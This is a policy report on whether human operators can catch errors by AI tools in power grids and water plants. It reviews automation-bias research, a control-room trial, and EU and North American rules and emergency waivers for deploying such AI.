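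Records of harm from tap water are incomplete. Most people with an upset stomach do not see a doctor, and those who do seldom learn whether tap water caused it. In Flint, residents complained for over a year before the city issued a lead advisory. Even if investigators found that a plant had added too little of a treatment chemical, they might blame the sensor and never check whether a model had responded badly to its readings.

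Near misses are even less likely to become known. The Oldsmar incident drew a federal investigation because people thought it was an attack, and its cause is still in dispute. When an operator corrects a wrong chemical dose set by an AI without reporting it, nobody has a reason to investigate, so water utilities need decision logs as much as grid operators do.

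## Can human operators catch the errors?

Utilities usually guard against AI errors by having a person make the final decision. In one experiment, people using an automated aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce and followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. The participants were students, so trained operators may do better. A test of one of the first AI tools in a grid control room included no bad advice, so it could not show whether they do.

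### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine can be harder than doing the job by hand. Designers automate work because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they understand well. The operator must handle the rest, including every situation the designers did not foresee.

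Operators learn how a process responds by adjusting it by hand every day, and they may lose that knowledge after two years of watching software do it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from software does not have that time, and something has usually gone wrong already.

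Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Even an attentive operator cannot repeat the software's calculation in time if the utility bought it because it weighs more data than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the answer looks reasonable.

She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually, but their successors won't have that experience. A trial with experienced dispatchers may therefore test an AI tool under better supervision than it will get later. CIGRE, an international association of power system engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid.

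### Missed events and wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid without checking it enough. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows the aid's bad advice despite evidence against it. FirstEnergy's operators made an omission error in 2003 when they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

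*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and other colleagues, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

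There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, out of the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

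Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average in the table implies 59%.) Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

The students underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. Telling operators that a tool is imperfect is a weak safeguard, because these students already believed the aid was imperfect.

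Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) argued that the gap between students with and without the aid should cause alarm about cockpit design. But over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where the aid failed.

On these figures, the aid does more harm than good if a mistake on one of the 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. In a power grid, an ordinary mistake might be a slightly expensive dispatch, while a missed failure might be an overloaded line. A utility that judges an aid by its total score would overlook this difference in harm.

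### Better on normal days, worse after a breakdown

Skitka's experiment only compared having the aid with not having it. A later meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation, from software that only gathers information to software that chooses an action and carries it out. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently performance rises or falls as automation increases.

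While the automation worked, having more of it was associated with better performance, with an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had had more automation tended to do worse (−0.34 across nine experiments). People's awareness of what the system was doing also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29), although results varied and two experiments found an improvement.

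The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the automation went from interpreting information to choosing an action. The correlation was 0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. For a grid or a water plant, this is roughly the step from an AI forecast to an AI recommendation. Operators would therefore lose much of their ability to recover from a breakdown before the AI controls any equipment.

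The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Judging by the figures for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin group, which also contributed to the meta-analysis. A rank correlation gives only the direction and consistency of an effect, so −0.90 does not mean performance fell by 90%.

The Berlin group's experiments with simulated process control also suggest that people follow wrong advice for different reasons. Some do not check all the relevant readings. Others look at a reading that contradicts the advice but discount it or fail to take it in. Requiring operators to open the relevant screen before approving a recommendation would help only those who check too few readings. In a log of opened screens, the others would wrongly appear to have checked properly.

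### Do trained crews do better?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included students, and only three included people with real expertise. The experts' results did not look noticeably different, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, have a more basic objection. They doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex workplace, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that can't be worked out from their parts. If they are right, the correlations may not apply to a control room, where several people share information and know the equipment well.

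Experienced people make these errors too. Radiologists at every level of experience became less accurate at reading mammograms when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the suggestions, but among pilots, the experienced ones were more prone to omission errors. Grid and water crews therefore probably share the students' tendency, though not their exact percentages.

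The test in a real control room took place at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated GridOptions, which recommends ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours. All eight senior operators who used the tool worked through 11 small tasks. Some needed help, but none failed.

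Three of the operators then used GridOptions more freely and rated their workload as minimal. The researchers had chosen two of the three for their excellent results in the first round, so these ratings may understate the typical workload. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test also included no situation where the AI's solution was less than ideal. The test is good evidence that operators can use GridOptions, but not that they would notice when it is wrong.

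Viebahn and colleagues add that a stressful situation might have produced different results. In two later sessions at TenneT, operators described their reasoning aloud as they worked. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) concludes from these sessions that forecasts become more certain as real time approaches, but time pressure increases. Operators can compare several scenarios a day ahead, but they need a single plan quickly after an unexpected outage.

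GridOptions is supposed to discourage blind trust by showing several options with evidence for and against each, but operators may not have time to compare them during an outage. For such moments, Koster and colleagues propose that the operator narrow the problem and the AI run a calculation lasting less than five minutes. The operator would then decide as quickly as possible, relying largely on intuition. They did not test how many bad plans operators would accept under these conditions.

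The European project AI4REALNET, which supported the GridOptions evaluation, has partly prepared for such a test. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the EU's research database, covers the year to September 2025. By then, the project had defined 62 performance measures, 12 scenarios and procedures for assessing operators' trust and workload, and had built software that simulates failures and cyberattacks. The report includes no results from operators. Adding deliberately wrong recommendations to these scenarios, with and without a tight deadline, would fill the most important gap in the TenneT study.

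### How many errors get through

A simple formula shows how much protection a human check provides:

Undetected error rate = AI's error rate × share of errors that operators fail to catch

Suppose an AI tool makes 10,000 recommendations a year. The table compares alert operators, who miss 5% of its errors, with less vigilant ones, who miss 40%, about the same share as Skitka's students. In the last row, the operators are even less vigilant, but the AI they supervise is more accurate.

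| AI's error rate | Errors per year | Share missed | Undetected errors per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 1% | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 80% | 8 |

Making the AI ten times as accurate usually reduces undetected errors, even if operators become less careful. But if operators were very alert before and then stop checking, more errors can get through than with the less accurate AI, 8 instead of 5. So a utility that measures how well its operators catch errors during an early trial should not assume that they will do as well after the AI improves.

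People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, because checking so seldom finds one. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and 90% of the wrong ones look odd to an operator, but so do 5% of the correct ones. If the AI's error rate is 1%, 585 recommendations will look odd, and 90 of those, or about one in seven, will be wrong. If the error rate is 0.1%, about 509 will look odd, and only 9 of those, or one in 57, will be wrong. An operator who investigates dozens of odd recommendations in a row and finds nothing wrong will be tempted to stop investigating.

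Operators also get less practice at catching errors. If five crews share the shifts and the AI makes ten errors a year, each crew encounters about two, and may not recognise either one.

Experiments can't easily reproduce the conditions of supervising an AI that is rarely wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for medical emergencies with 12 short scenarios, six of which included recommendations. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so that there would be enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance but not so many that participants would distrust the system. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12% of events. Operators who supervise an AI that is wrong once in a thousand times would probably miss a larger share of its errors than participants in either experiment, though neither tested this.

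The formula can also underestimate how many errors get through if a utility uses an average miss rate from quiet days. Suppose 80 of the AI's 100 errors occur in normal conditions, where operators miss 5%, and 20 occur in emergencies, where they miss 60%. Operators would miss four errors in normal conditions and 12 in emergencies, or 16 in total. Applying the 5% rate from a calm-weather trial to all 100 errors would have predicted five. This pattern is plausible for crisis tools, because unusual weather can make the model less accurate and leave operators less time to check its output.

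### Which remedies work?

Neither a second person nor a reminder to verify reduced errors of either kind in Skitka's second experiment, which gave 144 students the same kind of task. Some students worked alone and others in pairs, with the second person helping to watch the displays while doing multiplication problems. Some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. A second person on shift may be more useful in a real control room, but that person often has other work too.

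Training helped only when it covered automation bias. Students with the usual training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those who also learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. That is a useful reduction of about a third, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce missed events.

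Letting operators experience failures in a simulator might work better than only telling them about failures. Earlier research found that such practice affects how people work with automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used it. A utility could replay cases in which its own AI was wrong, mixed with ordinary ones. This would give operators practice and let the utility estimate the share of errors they miss, which it needs for the formula. Operators would probably be more alert in an exercise than at 4 a.m. on a normal shift, so the estimate would be too low.

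Making people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Pilots also tended to wrongly remember seeing the cues they expected. A utility operator may likewise sincerely remember a check that could not have happened, so the utility needs a log of the readings that were on the screen to review after an incident.

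Displaying the AI's uncertainty is promising but has less direct evidence behind it. It could help operators spot the few recommendations that most need checking, and researchers have designed grid agents that can alert the operator ahead of time. But an AI can be confidently wrong in conditions unlike its training data, and a low uncertainty figure would then discourage operators from checking. In the water plant with the drifting chlorine sensor, nothing would have caused the model to report uncertainty. Before relying on such a display, a utility should test whether the AI's reported uncertainty is higher in cases where it was wrong.

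None of these experiments tested whether regular practice without the aid helps, so the case for it rests on Bainbridge's argument and on the poorer manual performance in the meta-analysis. Such practice is still an easy precaution in many places. Water plant staff could choose the coagulant dose from jar tests one day a week and compare it with the AI's recommendation. Grid operators would mostly have to practise in a simulator, because experimenting with a live grid would put customers at risk.

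NERC is more hopeful about decision aids, arguing that well-designed ones free operators' attention for other work. The evidence is mixed. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid did not make the task feel easier or improve the students' joystick tracking. Of eight experiments in the meta-analysis that measured performance on a second task, three showed a clear improvement with more automation and five showed no link. NERC may well be right about an aid that replaces tedious searching through alarms, but the freed attention makes the grid safer only if operators use some of it to check the aid.

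### Authority to refuse

Operators must be able to act on the errors they notice. Flint's water quality supervisor gave a warning, but the city went ahead anyway. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn about arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

Gaube and colleagues break effective oversight into conditions that a utility can check. An operator has to receive the right information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. The operator also needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that is practical at that moment. For instance, a control room operator may have formal authority to reject an AI dispatch but no quick way to calculate another one. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.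 A utility that gives operators authority to refuse should therefore also keep a fallback ready and avoid penalising refusals that turn out to be unnecessary.

Gaube and colleagues also recommend oversight at several levels. Besides the operator on shift, someone should look for patterns over days or weeks, and someone else should enforce rules and contracts. An analyst who plots a month of chlorine doses against independent water samples could spot a slow drift that no operator would notice in one shift. The researchers tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found it helped clarify who was responsible for what, but they did not measure whether it led people to catch more errors.

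In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose matching the human role in critical infrastructure to the task. Software could act alone where people are too slow, such as in balancing load within milliseconds, as long as it has built-in limits and a fallback. A person would have to approve high-consequence actions, such as restoring service after a failure. In a crisis, people would set the AI's goals and limits.

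For steady, routine operation, the proposal is to have a person watch the AI and step in when necessary. This is its weakest part, because people are bad at long passive monitoring, as both Bainbridge and Gaube and colleagues point out. Runtime checks are a better first safeguard there, because boredom doesn't affect them. Operators would still need independent measurements, and time to look at them, to catch the errors that pass those checks.

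## What do the rules require, and what do they waive in an emergency?

In the EU and North America, the law does not require most forecasting AI to pass an accuracy test before operators put it into service. Emergency waivers therefore matter less for forecasting than for AI that controls equipment or protects people directly, for which the EU has set stricter rules that take effect in December 2027.

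| Area | What someone must check before AI goes live | Who can waive or relax the check |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in EU electricity and water supply | Accuracy, reliability and human oversight, from December 2027; the developer checks its own system | A national regulator; civil protection authorities can start first and ask afterwards |
| Major North American grid control centres | Whether new software weakens cyber security | The company itself, in listed emergencies |
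| US water treatment plants | Whether a new or substantially changed plant can meet water standards | The state, which also judges what counts as a substantial change |
| Flood forecasts from private companies | Usually nothing | Nobody needs to |

### When infrastructure AI counts as high-risk in the EU

Most duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to AI systems that it classes as *high-risk*. Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Point 2, in the copy published by SpringLex, covers AI intended as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. AI in a power grid or waterworks is therefore high-risk under this point only if it is intended as a safety component.

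The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

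The second route matters for systems such as an AI that sets chlorine doses. The supplier may sell it as a way to save chemicals, which is an efficiency purpose. But it should still qualify, because a failure could lead to a bad dose that leaves germs in the water.

An older part of the Act makes this less certain. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure directly but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A plant cannot run without a way to set its doses, so a company could argue that its dosing controller is part of normal operation rather than a safety component. The recital only helps to interpret the law, and the new definition supports the stronger argument, but no court has settled the question.

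The European Commission has published draft examples of what is high-risk. Those for electricity and water, from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, include the following:

| What the AI does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Finds unusual patterns in grid data to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | High-risk |
| Finds unusual patterns in grid data for an operator to check | Not high-risk |
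| Measures pressure in a drinking water network | High-risk |
| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | High-risk |
| Predicts power cuts and warns the control centre | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts electricity demand | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid, for example every 15 minutes | Not high-risk |

The top two rows could describe the same product. A supplier that wants to avoid the high-risk duties could write in its manual that an operator checks the patterns, and leave out the decisions the operator bases on them.

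The most troubling example is the forecasting of grid imbalances. The European Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead people inside and outside the company, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. It still excludes the forecasting system because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm. But a forecasting error would normally cause a power cut indirectly, by leaving the grid with too little reserve.

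For AI that predicts power cuts, the Commission reasons that a wrong warning does not cause an outage. That is true of false alarms, but it overlooks outages the system fails to predict, which operators who rely on its warnings may also miss. The Commission's better argument is that the grid has other safeguards and can run without the AI.

These classifications could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) date from May, two months before the EU adopted the new definition. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

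The draft also makes the classification depend on who uses the AI. The user must be a *critical entity*, an organisation that its government has designated under a separate EU law on resilience, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Governments had until July 17, 2026 to identify these entities (European Commission, 2026). The same dosing system could therefore be high-risk at a large city's waterworks but exempt in a small town whose utility has not been designated, even though the small town is less able to test it.

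Suppliers may not know which customers are critical entities. McCann FitzGerald notes that a utility does not have to tell the supplier about its designation, and can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in the purchase contract. A small utility without the designation could require the same, which may be its easiest way to get the protection.

Flood forecasting is mostly outside the Act's high-risk rules. Point 2 does not name it, and the Commission's only example that mentions flood risk is an AI system that links water levels to the management of locks for road traffic. A public website such as Flood Hub fits none of these descriptions. But another point in Annex III covers AI that sets priorities for sending out emergency services, so a flood model could become high-risk if a city used it to decide which districts get rescue crews first.

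### What the developer has to test

When the duties take effect, the developer of a high-risk system will have to test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, before anyone puts it into service. The developer will also have to manage known risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records and make the system log its operation. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy for a grid or water model, so a developer could choose average error as the measure and pass even if the model did badly in the rare conditions that matter most.

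The system must also let the people supervising it understand its limits, override it and stop it. Its user must assign supervision to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act mentions automation bias, but a legal duty to supervise does not ensure that people do it well. The Omnibus weakened a related rule on staff knowledge. Companies previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support staff learning, without guaranteeing a particular level of understanding.

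In most cases, nobody outside the company has to agree that the system passed. The Act calls the check a *conformity assessment*, and developers of infrastructure AI carry it out themselves, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. An independent body helps assess some biometric systems, such as face recognition, but not electricity or water systems under Annex III. The Commission can change this if self-assessment proves too weak and there are enough qualified assessors.

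Self-assessment is quick and is done by the people who know the software best. But the developer decides what to measure and whether the result is good enough, and it loses money by delaying release. Outsiders could challenge the scores of Google's flood model because Google had published its data. But EU countries will keep their lists of high-risk infrastructure systems at national level rather than in the public part of the EU's database, so outsiders may not know which systems to ask about.

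The Omnibus adds one useful duty for suppliers when a utility turns an existing AI product into a high-risk system, for example by adapting a general language model to advise on grid shutdowns. The original supplier must share technical documents and known failure modes, and give access for testing. Britain's grid operator lacked this kind of information about the Hornsea One wind farm in 2019. But a supplier can avoid the EU duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

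### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties for infrastructure were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus delayed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The European Union said the delay was needed because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. Without standards, a developer might have spent a lot of money on tests that a regulator later rejected.

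Systems already in use before the new date, and other copies of the same model, are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that lawfully sells one AI dosing system in November 2027 can keep selling that design in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

This gives suppliers a reason to hurry. A company that expects to need six more months of testing could instead sell a first unit before December 2027 and avoid the duties until it makes a major design change. The rule may therefore also discourage improvements. It is less clear whether retraining a model on new data, without redesigning it, would end the exemption. There is no evidence yet that any supplier of grid or water AI has rushed a product for this reason. A shortage of standards would also have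 caused problems under the original date.

The Act lets developers gain early experience by testing a system in real conditions before launch, under a plan and with safeguards. Each EU country must also have a supervised test programme, known as a *regulatory sandbox*, running by August 2, 2027. A utility could use either route for a shadow-mode trial.

### Using AI before the assessment is finished

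Under Article 46, the AI Act's emergency exception, a national *market surveillance authority*, the regulator that checks products on the market, can allow the use of a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the authority needs exceptional reasons of public security, protection of life and health, environmental protection, or protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets. A drought that threatened both a city's water supply and its power stations could meet several of these conditions.

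The exception lets a system go into use before its assessment is finished, but the regulator must first conclude that the system meets the Act's main requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. The permission is temporary, and the developer has to complete the assessment without undue delay. The regulator also informs the Commission and the other EU governments. If none of them objects within 15 days, the permission counts as justified.

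For electricity and water, the Act's self-assessment rule is a bigger weakness in a crisis than its emergency exception. Developers normally approve their own systems, but the emergency exception in Article 46 requires a regulator to conclude that the system complies, so it involves more outside checking than the ordinary route. A developer in a hurry would usually find it easier to rush its own assessment, which needs no one's permission.

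It is also unclear what evidence the regulator would rely on. If the developer has not finished the assessment, some documents that would show compliance may not exist. A small authority that received several requests after a storm could be as overloaded as the FDA's reviewers were in 2020.

Civil protection authorities have much more freedom. If there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, they can start using a high-risk system at once and ask for permission during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results.

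The rule on discarding results does not suit a flood. Suppose an authority uses an unassessed model to decide which streets to evacuate, and the regulator refuses permission two days later. The authority cannot undo the evacuation. If it deleted the model's output, investigators would also lose the best record of why it chose those streets. A regulator could sensibly interpret the rule as banning any further use of the output while allowing a copy to be kept for review, but Article 46 does not provide for this.

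A grid company or water utility normally cannot use this faster route and has to ask first, because it is not a civil protection authority.

No electricity or water operator has needed Article 46 yet. It has applied since August 2, 2026, but the duties it relaxes do not start until December 2027. Later uses may be hard to count, because regulators must tell other governments about them but not the public. The Article also sets no maximum for the "limited period" a permission can last.

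### North American grid standards

NERC writes the reliability standards for the North American grid, and US grid companies can face fines for breaking them. Two of these standards affect new control room software. Neither mentions AI, so an AI tool must meet the same requirements as any other program in the same role.

CIP-010 covers changes to computer systems. A company has to record the approved configuration of each important system, including its operating system, installed software and security patches. Installing an AI program on one of these systems changes the configuration, so the company has to check the effect on security. At the most critical sites, such as the control centres of large grid operators, it also has to test the change before live use, where this is technically feasible.

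The test only requires the company to show that its cyber security protections still work, for instance that the new program has not opened an unprotected network connection. The company does not have to show that the program's forecasts are accurate or its advice is safe, so an AI tool that recommended overloading a line could pass. A forecast that arrives from a supplier's own computers might not change the configuration at all, even if it strongly influences how much reserve the operator buys.

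Companies can skip the advance test during what NERC calls *CIP Exceptional Circumstances*. These include a risk of injury or death, a natural disaster, an equipment failure, a cyberattack that requires emergency help and a large-scale staff shortage. Each company decides for itself whether the conditions apply, under a policy it must write beforehand.

The exception makes sense for repairs. If an ice storm destroys a control room server, the operator needs a replacement running in minutes, and waiting for a security test could leave the operator unable to monitor the grid. But the wording doesn't limit the exception to restoring what was there before, so a company could also use it to install a new tool during a heatwave. The exception also covers staff shortages, which is particularly concerning because they are a common reason for wanting AI.

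TOP-010 covers monitoring tools once they are in use. It requires grid operators to have a procedure for judging the quality of their real-time data, telling control room staff when it is poor and correcting it. Transmission operators need a similar procedure for the analysis behind their assessments of the grid. The standard also requires a monitor that warns staff if the alarm system fails, which FirstEnergy's operators did not have in 2003.

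If an AI tool became part of that real-time analysis, TOP-010 would require the operator to set quality criteria for it and show staff when it falls short. This is closer to a performance check than anything in CIP-010, but the operator chooses the criteria, and the standard does not require a trial before launch. If an AI assistant kept running but left a serious alarm out of its summary, it might not trigger any warning, because the underlying alarm system would not have failed.

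There is no public count of how often companies have skipped the CIP-010 test, since they keep records that auditors can request but do not publish each use. A better-documented example comes from the pandemic. In March 2020, NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, announced that until the end of the year they would accept the effects of COVID-19 as a reason for failing to obtain or renew control room operators' certificates. They also let companies postpone some periodic tasks until July 31, case by case.

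That decision, which had nothing to do with AI, relaxed part of the human oversight of grids across a continent because of a crisis. The waiver was fairly careful, in that the regulators announced it publicly, tied it to specific requirements and gave each part an end date.

### When does an emergency end?

The US Department of Energy has a much stronger emergency power under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The department can order a power station to run, or companies to connect their lines, when it finds an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or "other causes". A company that breaks an environmental law because it obeyed the order is not liable. An order that may conflict with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the department can renew it.

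The power concerns electricity supply and does not let anyone skip AI testing. It is useful here only as an analogy for what can happen to a temporary exception.

Past governments mostly used section 202(c) for events such as hurricanes, heatwaves and winter storms. In May 2025 the department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, about a week before its planned retirement. It renewed the order in August and November, and gave similar orders to other plants about to close.

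Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the Campbell order, arguing that an emergency must be sudden and imminent, and that a retirement approved years earlier was neither. The department argued that it could act before a shortage occurred, citing forecasts of tight supply and the difficulty of reopening a closed plant.

An emergency power that could be used only after a blackout began would be of little use. But if a forecast of tight supply is enough to declare an emergency, the emergency can last as long as demand keeps growing. The department's regulations complicate the question because they define an emergency as an unexpected shortage but also allow for long shortages that result from poor planning.

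The same problem could arise under Article 46. Climate change will bring more heatwaves and floods for decades, so "exceptional reasons" to use unassessed AI could recur every summer. If a regulator renews a 90-day permission four times, the AI runs for more than a year without assessment, longer than many test programmes would have taken.

### Water plants and flood warnings

US water rules mostly regulate the plant, its staff and the water that leaves it. States that enforce the federal drinking water law must have a system to ensure that new or substantially modified plants can meet the standards. An engineer usually submits plans, and the state approves them before construction. A new treatment process would clearly need approval, but a software update that lets AI choose the chemical dose might not if the pumps and tanks stay the same.

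The rules on staff could be a stronger check. Under federal guidelines from 1999, states should require certification for anyone who makes treatment decisions that affect public health. Software cannot hold a certificate. If AI only recommends a dose, the certified operator who approves it clearly makes the decision. But if AI changes the dose itself every few minutes, the operator has at most decided to let it, and the guidelines were not written for that arrangement.

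Some states already have rules for plants that run without staff on site, and these rules are a suitable model for AI dosing. *Recommended Standards for Water Works*, a design guide from a group of US states and the province of Ontario, calls for a demonstration period before a surface water plant runs unattended. A certified operator stays on duty throughout, and the owner tests each critical component. The plant also needs alarms, automatic shutdown for serious faults and a way to operate it by hand. A state could apply the same conditions to AI dosing without a new law, and the demonstration period would be a better test than anything CIP-010 requires.

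Finally, the utility has to monitor the treated water. Plants that use rivers or lakes must keep the water they send out below a cloudiness limit and above a minimum disinfectant level, and larger plants must measure the disinfectant continuously. These limits apply whatever software sets the dose. They protect against sudden errors, but much less against a slowly drifting sensor, because the utility may be using that same sensor to show that it complies.

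The EPA relaxed enforcement of many routine monitoring duties for companies that could not meet them because of the COVID-19 pandemic. But it told drinking water utilities that it expected them to keep up normal operation and sampling. The agency evidently thought a crisis made these checks more important.

Private flood forecasts are usually validated by the companies that make them. In the United States, the National Weather Service issues the official warnings, but a company can publish its own flood forecast without a licence or an outside test. Some national agencies choose to test a private model, as the Czech institute did with Google's. An emergency manager can act on a forecast that no agency has checked.

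This freedom clearly benefits countries with few official forecasts, where compulsory approval might mean no warning. But it leaves a local official with little basis for choosing between a private model and the national service when they disagree. A national agency could help by publishing how often each model's past warnings were right and how many floods it missed, even if the agency couldn't ban any model.

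### Voluntary guidance and a rushed review

The most specific advice on AI in operational technology is not binding. In their December 2025 principles, the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners advise operators to ask first whether an established tool would do the job. They say operators who choose AI should set performance and safety requirements for it, and train staff to check its output against other instruments or their own senses.

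In the principles, the agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies expect operators to use language models mostly on the business side, and smaller predictive models closer to the equipment. A language model that recommends how to restore power would be hard to reconcile with this advice, but a tool that only finds the right page of a manual would not.

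In the agencies' worked example, an imaginary company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The main risk the example lists is replacing parts too early, and it omits the risk that the AI misses a failure and the generator breaks down. The Commission made a similar omission when it considered AI that predicts power cuts. Elsewhere, the agencies do warn that operators who rely too much on AI can overlook safety problems that the AI misses.

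The US government has also tried to assess the risks of AI in each part of the country's infrastructure. A presidential order in October 2023 gave the responsible agencies 90 days. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, examined the 17 assessments that nine agencies produced, and found that none fully covered six basic steps:

| Step | Assessments that fully covered it, out of 17 |
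|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 |
| Measure the level of each risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 |
| Match those remedies to the risks | 0 |

Only one assessment considered how likely a harmful event was. Without knowing the likelihood, an agency cannot tell whether a grid operator should worry more about frequent small forecasting errors or a rare wrong command to a breaker. Almost all the agencies listed remedies before working out which risks most needed them.

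The agencies told GAO that the 90-day deadline was one reason for the gaps. GAO also blamed incomplete instructions from the Department of Homeland Security. This is a documented case of time pressure weakening a safety review of AI, although the review was done on paper and put no system into service. GAO did not reveal which assessment came from which sector, so it is unclear whether energy or water did better than average.

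The department agreed to improve its instructions. But in January 2025, when the next assessments were due, President Trump revoked the order, which ended the requirement for annual reviews.

New York has taken a simpler approach. Its utility regulator launched an audit of gas, water and electric utilities on September 17, 2026, Walton reports. Including water is valuable because water companies' use of AI gets less attention than grid companies' use. The twice-yearly reports will not stop a utility from launching an untested tool, but they could help the regulator notice that several utilities have bought the same one, which no single company could see.

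### The case for waivers

Strict rules can do harm too, as the shortage of working COVID-19 tests in early 2020 showed. A control room that had to finish a security test before replacing a dead server would put its customers at risk. If people cannot follow a rule in an emergency, they will probably break it without telling anyone. An official waiver at least creates a record and makes someone responsible for ending the waiver.

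The case against waivers is strongest when an organisation can grant one to itself, as with CIP-010, or when the waiver has no end date. It is also stronger for new tools than for repairs, because a replacement server runs software the staff already know, while a new AI model brings unfamiliar faults into a control room already under strain. The exception in CIP-010 could reasonably cover only the restoration of earlier functions, with a separate, stricter procedure for adding new ones.

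That distinction works less well for floods. A town with no warning service has nothing to restore, and a new model may be its only chance of a warning. Article 46 rightly lets civil protection authorities act first in such a case. It would be safer with a fixed expiry date and a duty to keep the model's output, so that someone could later check whether the warnings were correct.

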